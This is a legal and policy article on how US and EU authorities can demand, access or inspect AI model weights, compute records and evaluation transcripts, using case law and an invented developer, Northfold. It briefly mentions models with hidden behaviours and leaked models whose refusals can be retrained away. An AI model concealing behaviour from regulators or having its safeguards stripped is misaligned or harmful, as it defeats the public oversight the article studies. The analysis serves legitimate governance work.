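# AI model weights and compute records under document demands and on-site inspections

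## What an AI company holds, and how authorities can reach it

Authorities can use three kinds of legal power to examine an artificial intelligence company. A *document demand* is a legally backed order to hand over records or answer questions, such as a subpoena in the United States or a request for information in the European Union. An *access order* requires the company to let officials use, test or look inside a system without anyone entering the company's premises. In an *on-site inspection*, officials enter the premises to examine, copy or seal what is there. Document demands and inspections are old powers whose limits American judges worked out in disputes over payroll ledgers, workshops and hotel registers, while access orders are much newer.

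An AI company holds ordinary paperwork, such as contracts, emails and board minutes, which fits into existing legal categories with little trouble. It also holds model weights, records of the computing used to produce the model, and data left over from testing it, which are harder to classify.

### Model weights

Developers train a model with software that runs enormous quantities of text or images through a network of simple calculations and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that network until the output improves. The final numbers are the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the word for all the learnable parameters that training produces. The developer saves the weights as files, and runs the model using those files and a much smaller amount of code that sets the order of the calculations.

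The size of the files is a matter of multiplication: the number of parameters times the bytes that each one takes up. Two bytes is a common choice, so for a model with one trillion parameters the sum is

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A portable hard drive holds that much. A network connection of one gigabit per second carries it in about four and a half hours.

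Some models depart from the rule of two bytes per parameter, because developers can store each number more or less precisely. Mistral's *Model weights*, a table the French developer publishes for users, lists a model of 123 billion parameters as needing 250 gigabytes of chip memory, which is slightly over two bytes per parameter. (This is memory in use, not the file on disk, but the arithmetic is the same.) In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) measured a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI at 958.52 gigabytes, about half of what the rule predicts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* page tags a sister version as using 8-bit numbers, or one byte each, which explains the difference. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the release as 1.56 terabytes, a little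 over half a byte per parameter. An authority that orders "the weights" therefore has to specify which ones, because the developer may well hold the same model at several levels of precision, along with intermediate copies saved during training.

### Compute records

Training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks and produces several kinds of records. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, logs which machines ran each job and when the job started and stopped. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider sends invoices listing the hours and the price. Whoever owns the chips keeps an inventory of them. The computation is also summarised as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that training consists of.

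If developers publicly disclose anything about their training compute, they tend to give only a summary. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training from one release to the next, describes a transparency index that asks for total operations, the length of the run, the hardware hours, the type and number of chips, and the name of the compute provider. The total needs only one significant figure, so a developer can report 5 × 10²⁵ operations for anything between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10²⁵, a range wide enough to hide a sizeable training run.

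*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, goes further and illustrates how the layers connect. The model's developers counted roughly 250,000 chip-hours, which at €2 an hour comes to €500,000. The first and longest phase took 235,000 of those hours. To calculate the operations in each phase, they converted its chip-hours to seconds and multiplied by the average speed of a chip. The last phase, for instance, took 4,000 chip-hours, or 14.4 million seconds, and 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, so each chip averaged 25 trillion operations a second. The total for all phases was 5.7 × 10²² operations, less than one percent of the 10²⁵ at which the EU AI Act's extra duties for models with "systemic risk" begin.

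Even this careful record leaves some figures unexplained. One phase ran on 64 chips for seven days, or 10,752 chip-hours, reasonably close to the 12,000 that the developers state. Another ran for about 20 hours on "up to" 512 chips. If all 512 had run throughout, the total would be 10,240 chip-hours, five times the 2,000 in the report. The run may have used far fewer chips for most of that time, which would explain the gap. The summary doesn't include enough detail to confirm this, but someone with the scheduler log could check in minutes.

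Two honest people can count the operations in a training run differently, depending on whether they include calculations that chips often repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A declaration can also be deliberately false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer with its own data centre who claims that 80% of its computing serves users, when the entire building is busy with one training run. Counting the chips on site is one way to check the total amount of computing, but it doesn't show how much of it goes to training and how much to serving users.

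According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that companies report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, called for reports from both developers and the cloud companies that host very large clusters. This was sensible because each holds part of the record that the other lacks.

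### Evaluation data

Evaluation data consists of the questions or tasks that testers set, the model's outputs, the scores, and the logs of each test. A score can be a few lines of text with the name of the test, a date and a number, but the full record behind it may run to thousands of transcripts. When the model works as an agent, using a computer by itself, the log contains every command it issued.

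An investigator can learn from a score how often a model failed a test, but needs the transcripts to see how it failed. Disclosing the transcripts also matters to the company and to people outside it. Transcripts contain the test questions, which often belong to someone else and lose their value once developers can train on them. If a model helps with biological weapons during a test, the transcript will also contain that help.

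Officials who can use the model can also run new tests and produce their own evaluation data. But nobody can observe a training run again once it has finished, so any details of its compute use that neither the company nor its provider logged are lost.

### The three powers compared

| | Document demand | Access order | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the material | The authority describes it; the company finds what matches | The authority names the components and the kind of access; officials choose what to try | Officials, on the spot |
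| Who handles it | The company's staff and lawyers | The company opens the system; officials or their experts work in it | Officials |
| Warning | Until the deadline | Until the deadline, sometimes after a preliminary dialogue | Possibly none |
| Who reviews the order beforehand | Usually nobody, but the company may object | In the EU, no judge | Often a judge |

An agency can demand documents without searching the place where they are kept. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984), a labour official had walked into the lobby of a North Dakota motel and served an administrative subpoena, a document demand issued by an agency. It told an employee to bring payroll and sales records to a government office about 25 miles away. The Court saw no need for a warrant, because the official had not forced a way into private areas or searched anything. The motel could still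 challenge the demand in court before it suffered any penalty for refusing, a protection American lawyers call precompliance review.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act similarly lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, what it wants and the deadline, and the company then supplies the material itself. The weakness is that the Commission can fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers only if it first suspects that something is missing.

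Access orders partly solve that problem. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the European powers over models as an escalating sequence. The second step is the European Commission's power under Article 92 to order access to a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can use it when documents have proved insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. It must first consult a board of member states, but it does not need a judge's approval. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 (2026), access can range from an ordinary API, through which paying customers send questions to a model, to the source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging so that the company does not learn which tests the officials ran.

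On-site inspections leave the company almost no role in choosing what authorities see, which is why a judge is often involved. In the United States, the standard for an inspection warrant is lower than for a criminal search. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that a workplace inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that the inspection follows reasonable standards. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a case about police checks of hotel registers, the Court added that an officer who reasonably fears tampering may guard the register until a hearing takes place. A computer file is harder to guard than a paper register because an administrator can delete it from another continent.

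The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 75a to the AI Act. The article lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal rooms and records. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The power covers certain AI systems, meaning the products people use, which EU law treats separately from the models inside them. It also allows remote inspections over a network connection, which closely resemble access orders.

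*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways for officials to inspect an AI company's offices under treaties between states. They would conduct interviews, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code. They could do all of this without taking the model weights away.

### Why a copy of the weights is not an ordinary document

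Unlike a copied ledger, which shows what a company did, a copied set of weights can do what the company's product does when run on suitable chips with suitable code. Whoever has the file can exploit the model for their own ends, as RAND points out, and benefits from the data, research and computing that went into it without paying for them.

Openly published models show that someone who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, seven providers were already offering it to customers. K3 needs a powerful server with many chips, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, but that is not a high obstacle for a government or for a thief who steals from one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported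 that a compressed version of that model runs on four Nvidia chips. A leaked copy cannot be recalled, and anyone who holds a copy can retrain it and may remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

The weights file is valuable, but officials can learn almost nothing by reading it. It contains only numbers, which don't reveal on inspection whether the model lies or what it knows about chemistry. To find out, officials have to run the model and question it, or study its inner workings with specialised tools. An authority that takes a copy therefore takes on the security risk immediately, but learns about the model only later, if it has the staff and machines to study it.

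This is the best argument for access without a copy, and the companies favor it too. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI explained that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models by API so that weights and source code stayed under control. But the company then runs the machine, so officials must trust that the model answering them is the one they asked about, with the same settings that customers get. An ordinary API also shows them only the model's answers, not its internal workings. A copy on the authority's own computers would remove that dependence on the company, but whether this is worth the risk depends on how well the authority can protect two terabytes of data that many people would like to steal.

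### A hypothetical company

Northfold, an invented American developer, has a single model of one trillion parameters. It keeps the model's two terabytes of weights on servers in Oregon. Its European office is in Dublin, where lawyers, sales staff and a few engineers work on laptops that can connect to the company's systems elsewhere. A cloud provider stores Northfold's evaluation data in Frankfurt, including test questions that belong to outside experts. The same provider rented Northfold the chips for training, so the compute records are split between the two companies. Northfold has the scheduler logs and the summary figure, and the provider has the chip inventory and its own copy of the invoices.

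Officials inspecting Northfold's Dublin office would not find the weights or the test data stored there, though they might find a laptop that can access both. A document demand to Northfold for everything it holds on the training run would produce the logs but not the inventory, which the cloud provider holds. To compare these two halves of the compute record, an authority would have to send a second demand to the provider.

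## Subpoenas and searches in United States law, 1886 to 2018

Two amendments to the United States Constitution limit what officials can demand or search. The Fourth forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only on probable cause, which in a criminal case means good reason to think that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Fifth protects people from having to testify against themselves in criminal cases. An official who enters a company's office to read its files is plainly searching it, but it is less clear whether ordering the company to send those files is also a search. The Supreme Court at first treated the two alike and took sixty years to separate them. As a result, an American agency with the right statutory authority can get Northfold's compute records much more easily than it can enter Northfold's offices.

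### Orders to produce records

In 1884 the United States claimed 35 cases of plate glass from E. A. Boyd & Sons, a New York importer, on the ground that someone had cheated customs. To prove this, the government needed the firm's invoice for an earlier shipment. A statute let the judge order the firm to produce it and treat the government's allegations as confessed if the firm refused. The firm handed over the invoice under protest and lost the glass. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result in *Boyd v. United States* (1886). Justice Joseph Bradley admitted that nobody had broken into a house or gone through anyone's papers, but he held that the Fourth Amendment applied because the order had the same purpose as a search, to force evidence out of its owner. He also held that using the invoice to take the glass violated the Fifth Amendment.

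Taken literally, *Boyd* would have stopped regulators from demanding almost anything that might expose a company to a penalty. But Bradley exempted books that the law required makers of taxed goods to keep for revenue officers, and a compute log that a statute required developers to keep would look rather similar. Encyclopedia.com's *Boyd v. United States* quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's belief that people would remember the case "as long as civil liberty lives in the United States", but it praises the opinion's sentiments more than its logic.

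In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case that arose from a grand jury's antitrust inquiry into two large corporations, the American Tobacco Company and MacAndrews & Forbes. The grand jury had ordered Hale, the secretary and treasurer of MacAndrews & Forbes, to bring the firm's contracts and correspondence with six companies and every letter it had ever received from more than a dozen others. He refused to produce any papers or answer questions about the business, and a judge held him in contempt.

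The Court gave corporations half of what *Boyd* had given the glass importers. A corporation cannot plead self-incrimination, because the state creates it, grants it privileges, and may look into how it has used them. It does keep some protection against unreasonable searches, and this subpoena was far too broad. Justice Henry Brown wondered how the firm could carry on business without so many of its papers. (Hale lost anyway, since the breadth of the subpoena did not excuse his refusal to cooperate at all.)

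Brown's worry about disrupting a company's business seems odd today, because Northfold could give an agency a full copy of its logs or weights and keep working as usual. With weights, the harm comes from the existence of a second copy, which Brown had no reason to consider.

Justice Joseph McKenna agreed with the outcome in *Hale* but thought it was wrong to compare a subpoena to a search. In a search, an officer handles the things themselves, perhaps secretly and by force. Serving a subpoena is "but the delivery of a paper to a party", who can fight it in court before anyone enforces it. McKenna's distinction outlasted Brown's Fourth Amendment reasoning, although only he and, on different grounds, Justice John Harlan wrote concurrences departing from that reasoning.

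In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a milder standard to subpoenas for documents than to physical searches. Two newspaper publishers, one in Oklahoma and one in New Jersey, had refused to give payroll and circulation records to the official who enforced the federal wage law. Justice Wiley Rutledge wrote for the Court that there had been no actual search, because no officer had tried to enter the publishers' premises against their will. At most there had been a "constructive" search, meaning a search by analogy. A court can enforce such a subpoena without probable cause if it finds that Congress authorised the investigation, that the purpose is one Congress may pursue, and that the documents are relevant. The agency must also specify the documents adequately for the inquiry, without demanding too much. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because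 he thought that subpoenas issued by officials instead of judges invited abuse.

The publishers also argued that the wage law did not cover them, and that the official had to prove it did before he could see their books. The New Jersey paper had some basis for this, since it sent only 278 of its roughly 23,000 daily copies out of the state. But Rutledge held that the official could use the subpoena to find out whether the law applied. This matters for AI because statutes often apply only above a certain amount of training compute, and the compute records are the evidence of whether a company has reached it. Northfold therefore could not withhold its scheduler logs by insisting that its training run was too small, because the agency may look at the logs to check.

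### The modern test and its limits

Lawyers usually quote the test for an agency's demand for information from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had obtained a court decree against salt producers over how they priced and sold salt, and later ordered them to report in detail on how they were complying. The companies called this a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, was willing to assume that it was one. He wrote that an agency, like a grand jury, can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

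One of the salt companies warned that an agency with this much power could make car manufacturers file cars with their reports. Jackson agreed that the power stopped well short of that. His answer is the closest thing in these older cases to a ruling on model weights, since the weights, like the car, are the company's product. But he was interpreting a statute about reports, and a weights file is clearly not a report. Under a statute that covers electronic files or "tangible things", the question would instead be whether taking the weights is reasonable.

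Jackson also expected companies to ask the agency for better terms before complaining to a judge, which the salt producers had not done. Northfold could follow this advice if an agency demanded the weights to check that the model customers use is the one Northfold tested. The company could offer a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. It could also offer to let officials make the comparison on its own servers. If the agency insisted on a copy, Northfold could show the court a record of the easier and safer alternatives it had offered.

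The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964) turned the same ideas into a test for tax investigations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to re-examine two years of records from the William Penn Laundry. The normal three-year limit on extra tax had run out, so only fraud could justify reopening those years. The laundry's president asked what evidence of fraud the agents had, but they refused to tell him, and the Court held that they did not have to. The IRS must show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the records may be relevant to that purpose, that it does not already have the information, and that it has followed its own procedures. A judge can refuse to enforce a summons issued to harass someone or to force a settlement in another dispute, but the taxpayer must prove the improper purpose. Three dissenting justices wanted the IRS to satisfy a judge that it was not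 reopening old years capriciously.

Northfold is therefore unlikely to avoid producing its compute logs merely because there are so many of them. In a 1924 opinion that Rutledge later distinguished, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes condemned searches through all of a company's papers in the hope of finding something, but courts have read this as a rule about relevance. In *Adams v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1961), the Eighth Circuit enforced demands that a lower court had found too broad, because breadth alone is no defence when the material is relevant. An order for every scheduler log from one named training run, between two dates, would almost certainly meet this standard. An order for all logs from Northfold's machines since its founding might not, unless the agency could explain why it needed them.

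A demand for the weights is harder to justify. They are highly relevant if the agency wants to know whether the model contains a hidden behaviour, but they hardly help it learn how much computing the training run used. The size of the file shows roughly how many parameters the model has, not how long the company trained it. Even when the weights are relevant, a demand for "the weights" may be too indefinite, since Northfold could be keeping several versions.

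The other half of Northfold's compute record belongs to its cloud provider, so Northfold may have no constitutional objection if an agency asks the provider for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* traces this rule to a 1976 decision that a bank customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records about him. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which Chief Justice John Roberts called a narrow decision, the Supreme Court limited the rule by requiring a warrant for a long run of a person's phone-location records. An invoice for chip-hours looks much more like a bank statement than a record of someone's movements. Northfold's own files stored with the provider, such as its evaluation data, fall under separate rules for warrants to cloud companies.

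### Self-incrimination and the people who hold the files

*Hale* denied corporations the Fifth Amendment privilege, but a corporation must rely on an employee to produce its files, and that employee may be the person who committed the crime. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), a company president refused to give a grand jury the company's letter books because they might incriminate him. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that whoever controls a company's papers must produce them, even if they incriminate that person.

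Later defendants argued that handing over papers is itself testimony, an argument that began with *Fisher v. United States* (1976). The tax authority had asked lawyers for papers that accountants had prepared for the lawyers' clients. The Court held that the contents of such papers are not compelled testimony, because nobody forced anyone to write them. But handing them over can be testimony, because a person who responds to a subpoena tacitly admits that the papers exist, that he has them, and that they are the ones the government described. If the government already knows all this, the admission adds nothing and the privilege against self-incrimination does not apply. Lawyers call this the act-of-production doctrine.

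*United States v. Hubbell* (2000) shows how much the Fifth Amendment can protect someone who produces documents under subpoena. Prosecutors promised Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, immunity for the act of producing documents, and he handed over 13,120 pages in response to a subpoena with eleven broad categories. They then used the pages to build a new case against him. The Supreme Court held that they could not, because they had not known what documents he had and had relied on his judgment about which ones fit the categories.

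People who hold company records cannot use this doctrine to refuse to produce them. Randy Braswell ran two small companies largely by himself and argued that producing their records would amount to his own testimony. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them. But it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had personally handed over the records. They could say only that the company had.

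If Northfold receives a subpoena for its training logs, the engineer in charge must collect them even if they show that he falsified the compute total. But if prosecutors suspect that he secretly took home a drive with a copy of the weights, and they order him personally to hand it over, he would be admitting that he has it by complying. He has a good argument for refusing unless prosecutors can already show that he has it. They may prefer to get a warrant and search his house, because then the officers find the drive themselves and he does not have to do anything.

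### Warrants for inspections

On 5 June 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases about people who had turned away inspectors. *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San Francisco* concerned a housing inspection, and *See v. City of Seattle* concerned a fire inspection of a locked warehouse. In both, the Court required a warrant when the occupier does not consent.

The Court in *Camara* also made the administrative warrant easier to obtain. The inspector needs probable cause, but, as TMCEC's *Camara v. S.F. Mun. Court* (2023) explains, not the kind of proof that police need to search for evidence of a crime. It is enough that the visit fits reasonable standards for inspecting an area. Those standards can depend on how much time has passed or on the type of building, according to the opinion as quoted in Casebriefs' *Camara v. Municipal Court of the City and County of San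 Francisco*. The Court gave the example of faulty wiring, which can't be seen from the street and which even the resident may not know about. An inspector who needed evidence against each flat would miss most of it. Poor security around a set of weights is similarly invisible from outside.

*See* also contains an early statement of precompliance review. The justices explained that an agency can subpoena the documents it chooses, but an inspector cannot enforce the demand on the spot.

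*Marshall v. Barlow's*, a 1978 workplace-safety case, began when an inspector arrived at a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about him. Nobody had; the agency's selection process had picked his firm. The government argued that any company in interstate commerce should expect inspections without a warrant. The Court rejected that argument because it would have covered nearly every business in the country, but said that a judge could issue a warrant based on a neutral plan for choosing firms.

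An agency with a statutory power to inspect AI developers could write such a plan fairly easily. It might make yearly visits to every company whose declared training compute exceeds a certain figure, and show the judge the list. With the warrant, inspectors could enter the company's building in Oregon, count chips and compare the scheduler's entries with the machines in front of them. Their authority to leave with the weights is more doubtful. The plan would justify looking at a server room, but a careful judge would want a separate reason to let officials keep a copy of the most valuable file in it.

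Under *Lone Steer*, the motel case, they could leave a subpoena with Northfold's receptionist and wait for the logs, but they could not go any further into the building without a warrant or consent.

### The exception for closely regulated businesses

Joseph Burger dismantled cars in a Brooklyn junkyard. In 1982 police officers asked for his licence and his record of the vehicles in the yard. He had neither, so they searched the yard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles and parts. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were closely regulated, and people who enter such a business can expect less privacy.

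The Court set three conditions for warrantless inspections of these businesses. The regulation must serve a substantial government interest. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work. And the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving the owner notice that inspections will happen and restricting when, where and how officials carry them out. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that New York did not regulate junkyards very heavily. If a licence, a fee and a record book were enough, he thought, nearly every business would count as heavily regulated.

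*City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the 2015 hotel-register case, partly answered this objection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* noted, although three of the dissenting justices thought they did. Sotomayor asked whether the business posed a clear and significant risk to the public, and found that ordinary licensing and hygiene rules did not amount to close regulation. Even if hotels had qualified, the city had not shown that warrantless inspections were necessary or that its programme was an adequate substitute for warrants, a point that HuffPost (2015) emphasised in an opinion piece welcoming the decision.

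Officials cannot avoid *Patel* simply by demanding documents. Texas law let the state attorney general demand immediate access to a company's records. A company called Spirit challenged this, and the Fifth Circuit (2025) agreed that demanding immediate compliance, without a chance for prior review, violated the rule in *Patel*. The law changed before the appeal ended. An agency that ordered Northfold's staff to open the scheduler logs on the spot, under threat of a fine, would violate the same rule unless the exception applied.

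The best precedent for treating frontier AI as the fifth closely regulated industry is *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case. The mine owner argued that his part of the industry had only a short history of regulation. The Court replied that if the length of regulation were the only test, new industries with enormous safety risks, such as nuclear power, could never face warrantless inspections. Many legislators now describe frontier AI as a new industry with catastrophic risks. California and New York already require developers to write and update plans for severe or catastrophic risks, according to Akerman, a law firm. Digital evidence is also easy to destroy, which favours surprise inspections.

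The case against treating AI development as a closely regulated industry, open to warrantless inspection, is that it is lightly regulated. Akerman also found that neither state had a clear way to check whether developers follow their plans, a gap that an Illinois bill was meant to fill with yearly audits. It found that the industry had otherwise run mostly on voluntary commitments. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes federal oversight of frontier AI as working increasingly through existing powers and informal contacts with companies. AI developers do not need a licence to operate, as a junkyard owner in New York did. AI companies also have no history of warrantless inspections, which counts against the government in the Tenth Circuit. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the test, judges there consider that history, how extensive the rules are, whether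 other jurisdictions have similar ones, and the danger the business might pose.

That test comes from a dispute over a Kansas rule that required licensed kennels to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. A kennel owner named Johnson sued, and the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether his business was closely regulated at all. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Johnson v. Smith* (2023) argued for a narrow reading, under which the government must, after *Patel*, show a significant public risk and pervasive regulation, and then satisfy *Burger* as well. Businesses and business groups have made similar arguments in other cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* accused a trial judge of stretching the exception too far, and Google, which now builds frontier models, filed a brief in *Patel* against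 applying it to hotels. None of these sources are neutral, but the four-industry list gives their argument weight.

The exception still applies to the industries on that list. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that a California law on gun dealers would be valid on its face under *Burger* even if it authorised inspections. The exception's limits are less certain. *Thompson v. Wilson* concerns a state rule that makes Maine lobstermen carry GPS trackers on their boats. The dispute, as described in a brief supporting the lobstermen (Milito, Smith and colleagues, 2026), includes whether such constant monitoring is a trespass that a warrantless regulatory scheme cannot justify. A rule that made developers install devices to report on their chips around the clock would raise the same question.

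Under current law, a court would probably not treat Northfold as closely regulated. Congress could change that with a licensing system, detailed operating rules and scheduled inspections. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large developers as companies instead of covering particular models or uses. Such a law would at least give judges an industry they could recognise as regulated.

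Even then, the government would have to show that warrants would not be enough. This would be difficult for compute records, because an inspection with a warrant can already be unannounced and the cloud provider holds part of the record. Northfold also has no commercial reason to get rid of its weights, whereas stolen cars leave a junkyard quickly. The government's best argument would be that an employee could delete intermediate copies and test logs in seconds, and that nobody else may have them.

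### Trade secrets in government hands

None of these rules determine what happens to a secret once the government has it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides approved. The Environmental Protection Agency could use some of the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that this use and disclosure took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment also forbids.

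The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, and that disclosure can destroy them, because their value depends on keeping others out. But whether the government had to pay depended on what it had promised at the time. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide statute expressly guaranteed confidentiality, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. Monsanto had no such promise for data it submitted before or after those years. After 1978, it knew how the agency might use the data and chose to apply for approval anyway.

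The wording of any confidentiality promise would therefore matter a great deal to Northfold. If an AI statute guaranteed secrecy for compute records, the company would have a claim if officials later published them, but a much weaker one if the statute had announced in advance that it would publish summary figures. Still, Monsanto chose to submit its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, a choice that the recipient of a subpoena lacks. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special government benefit of that kind. Northfold could say the same about selling access to a model and argue that *Monsanto*'s reasoning about consent does not apply to an order to hand over its weights.

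The remedy is also a poor fit for weights. Under *Monsanto*, a company can sue for compensation after the government discloses or uses its secret, and the Court would not block the disclosure in advance as long as that suit was available. Money can compensate a company for a competitor's use of its pesticide data, but it can't stop a stranger from running a leaked model. The case also concerned disclosures that the agency intended, so a company whose weights leaked because hackers broke into a government server would need a different legal basis for a claim.

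### Copying everything and searching it later

The problem of copies is most serious under a criminal warrant, because officers rarely sort digital files on the spot. Since 2009, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has expressly let them seize storage devices or copy the contents and look for relevant files later. They normally have 14 days to seize or copy the data, but the rule sets no deadline for the later review, and they can keep a copy of what they took. A warrant still requires probable cause, so an agency that only wants to check compliance cannot use one.

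In an investigation of steroids in baseball, federal agents had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten players at Comprehensive Drug Testing, a California company that ran the sport's testing programme. They copied a computer directory that also contained results for hundreds of other people, read through it, and used what they found to seek more evidence. In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing*, the federal appeals court for the western states largely sided with the players and the company. Its 2009 opinion told judges to require that specialists outside the investigation separate the relevant files. The government was to return or destroy the rest and give up any claim to use evidence it happened to see while sorting. In 2010 the court reissued the opinion and moved these instructions into a concurrence by Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, which made them only advisory.

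Oregon is in that court's territory. If prosecutors had probable cause to believe that Northfold had lied about its training compute, they could get a warrant for the scheduler logs. If the logs and the weights were on the same storage system, agents might copy both, taking two terabytes of weights to a government building to read a few gigabytes of logs. A judge could instead order them to copy the logs on site, or have separate staff remove the weights before investigators see anything. Northfold could also ask the court for its property back under Rule 41, but it would have to move quickly because the copy could be stolen for as long as it exists.

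Unlike drug-test results, seized model weights can be run. Agents who have the file can load it onto a cluster of chips and query the model. The Supreme Court has not decided whether permission to seize a model includes permission to run it. Investigators who intend to run one would be wise to request that permission in the warrant application and to tell the judge where the machine will be and who can use it.

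## Information requests and inspections in European law, 1989 to 2026

When the European Commission enforces the European Union's competition rules, which forbid cartels and abuses of market power, it can order a company to answer questions or admit inspectors. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it without going to court, whereas an American agency has to go to court to enforce a subpoena. Judges usually review the Commission's order only afterwards, if the company sues.

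Regulation 1/2003 gives the European Commission both powers. Under Article 18 it can send a request for information, the European version of a document demand. A company may ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. It must answer a request that the Commission adopts as a formal decision. Under Article 20 officials can carry out an on-site inspection, which competition lawyers call a dawn raid. They can enter business premises, examine records on any medium, take copies, seal rooms and ask staff to explain what they find. Article 21 lets them enter other places and copy records there, including in the homes of directors and staff, but only for serious infringements and only with a national judge's permission.

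Failing to comply with a formal decision can cost a company up to 1% of its yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the failure continues.

Later digital laws borrow heavily from this regulation, for example in Article 75a of the AI Act. According to The National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*, the consumer-law proposals that the Commission published on 11 November 2026 also mirror the competition model and would let inspectors require explanations of IT systems and algorithms.

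### Questions a company can refuse

In *Orkem* (1989) the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave companies a limited privilege against self-incrimination, which American corporations don't have at all. The Commission suspected Orkem, a French chemical company, of belonging to a plastics cartel and sent it a list of questions. The Court held that a company must state facts and hand over existing documents even if they help to prove the case against it. But the Commission has to prove the infringement, so it can't demand an answer that amounts to an admission. Orkem therefore had to describe the circumstances in which the producers had met, but not the measures they had coordinated to support their prices, because any answer would have conceded that they were acting together.

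If the Commission asked Northfold how many operations its training run had used, the company would have to answer and produce its existing scheduler logs. It could refuse to explain why it had deceived a regulator about the total. An engineer personally under investigation might have a broader right to refuse. In a 2021 case about insider dealing, the Court of Justice let individuals stay silent when their answers could expose them to penalties of a criminal nature.

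### Search terms and the test of necessity

Article 18 covers only "necessary" information. The courts ask whether the Commission, when it sent the request, could reasonably suppose that the information would help it find out whether the suspected infringement had happened. This is close to the American test of relevance, except that the Commission must first say what it suspects, while an American agency can investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a decision that ordered HeidelbergCement, a German cement maker, to answer a very long questionnaire, because the Commission had been investigating for years and still described its suspicions too vaguely.

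*T-451/20* (Alessi, 2026) recounts the hardest dispute over necessity, which began with leaked Facebook documents that the British Parliament published. In March 2019 the Commission asked Facebook's owner, Meta, for several categories of internal documents. Meta decided for itself what fitted the categories and sent only a handful of documents. In November the Commission instead named certain employees, known as custodians, and specified a period and a list of search terms. Meta had to hand over every document in those employees' files that contained one of the terms, even if it was irrelevant to the case.

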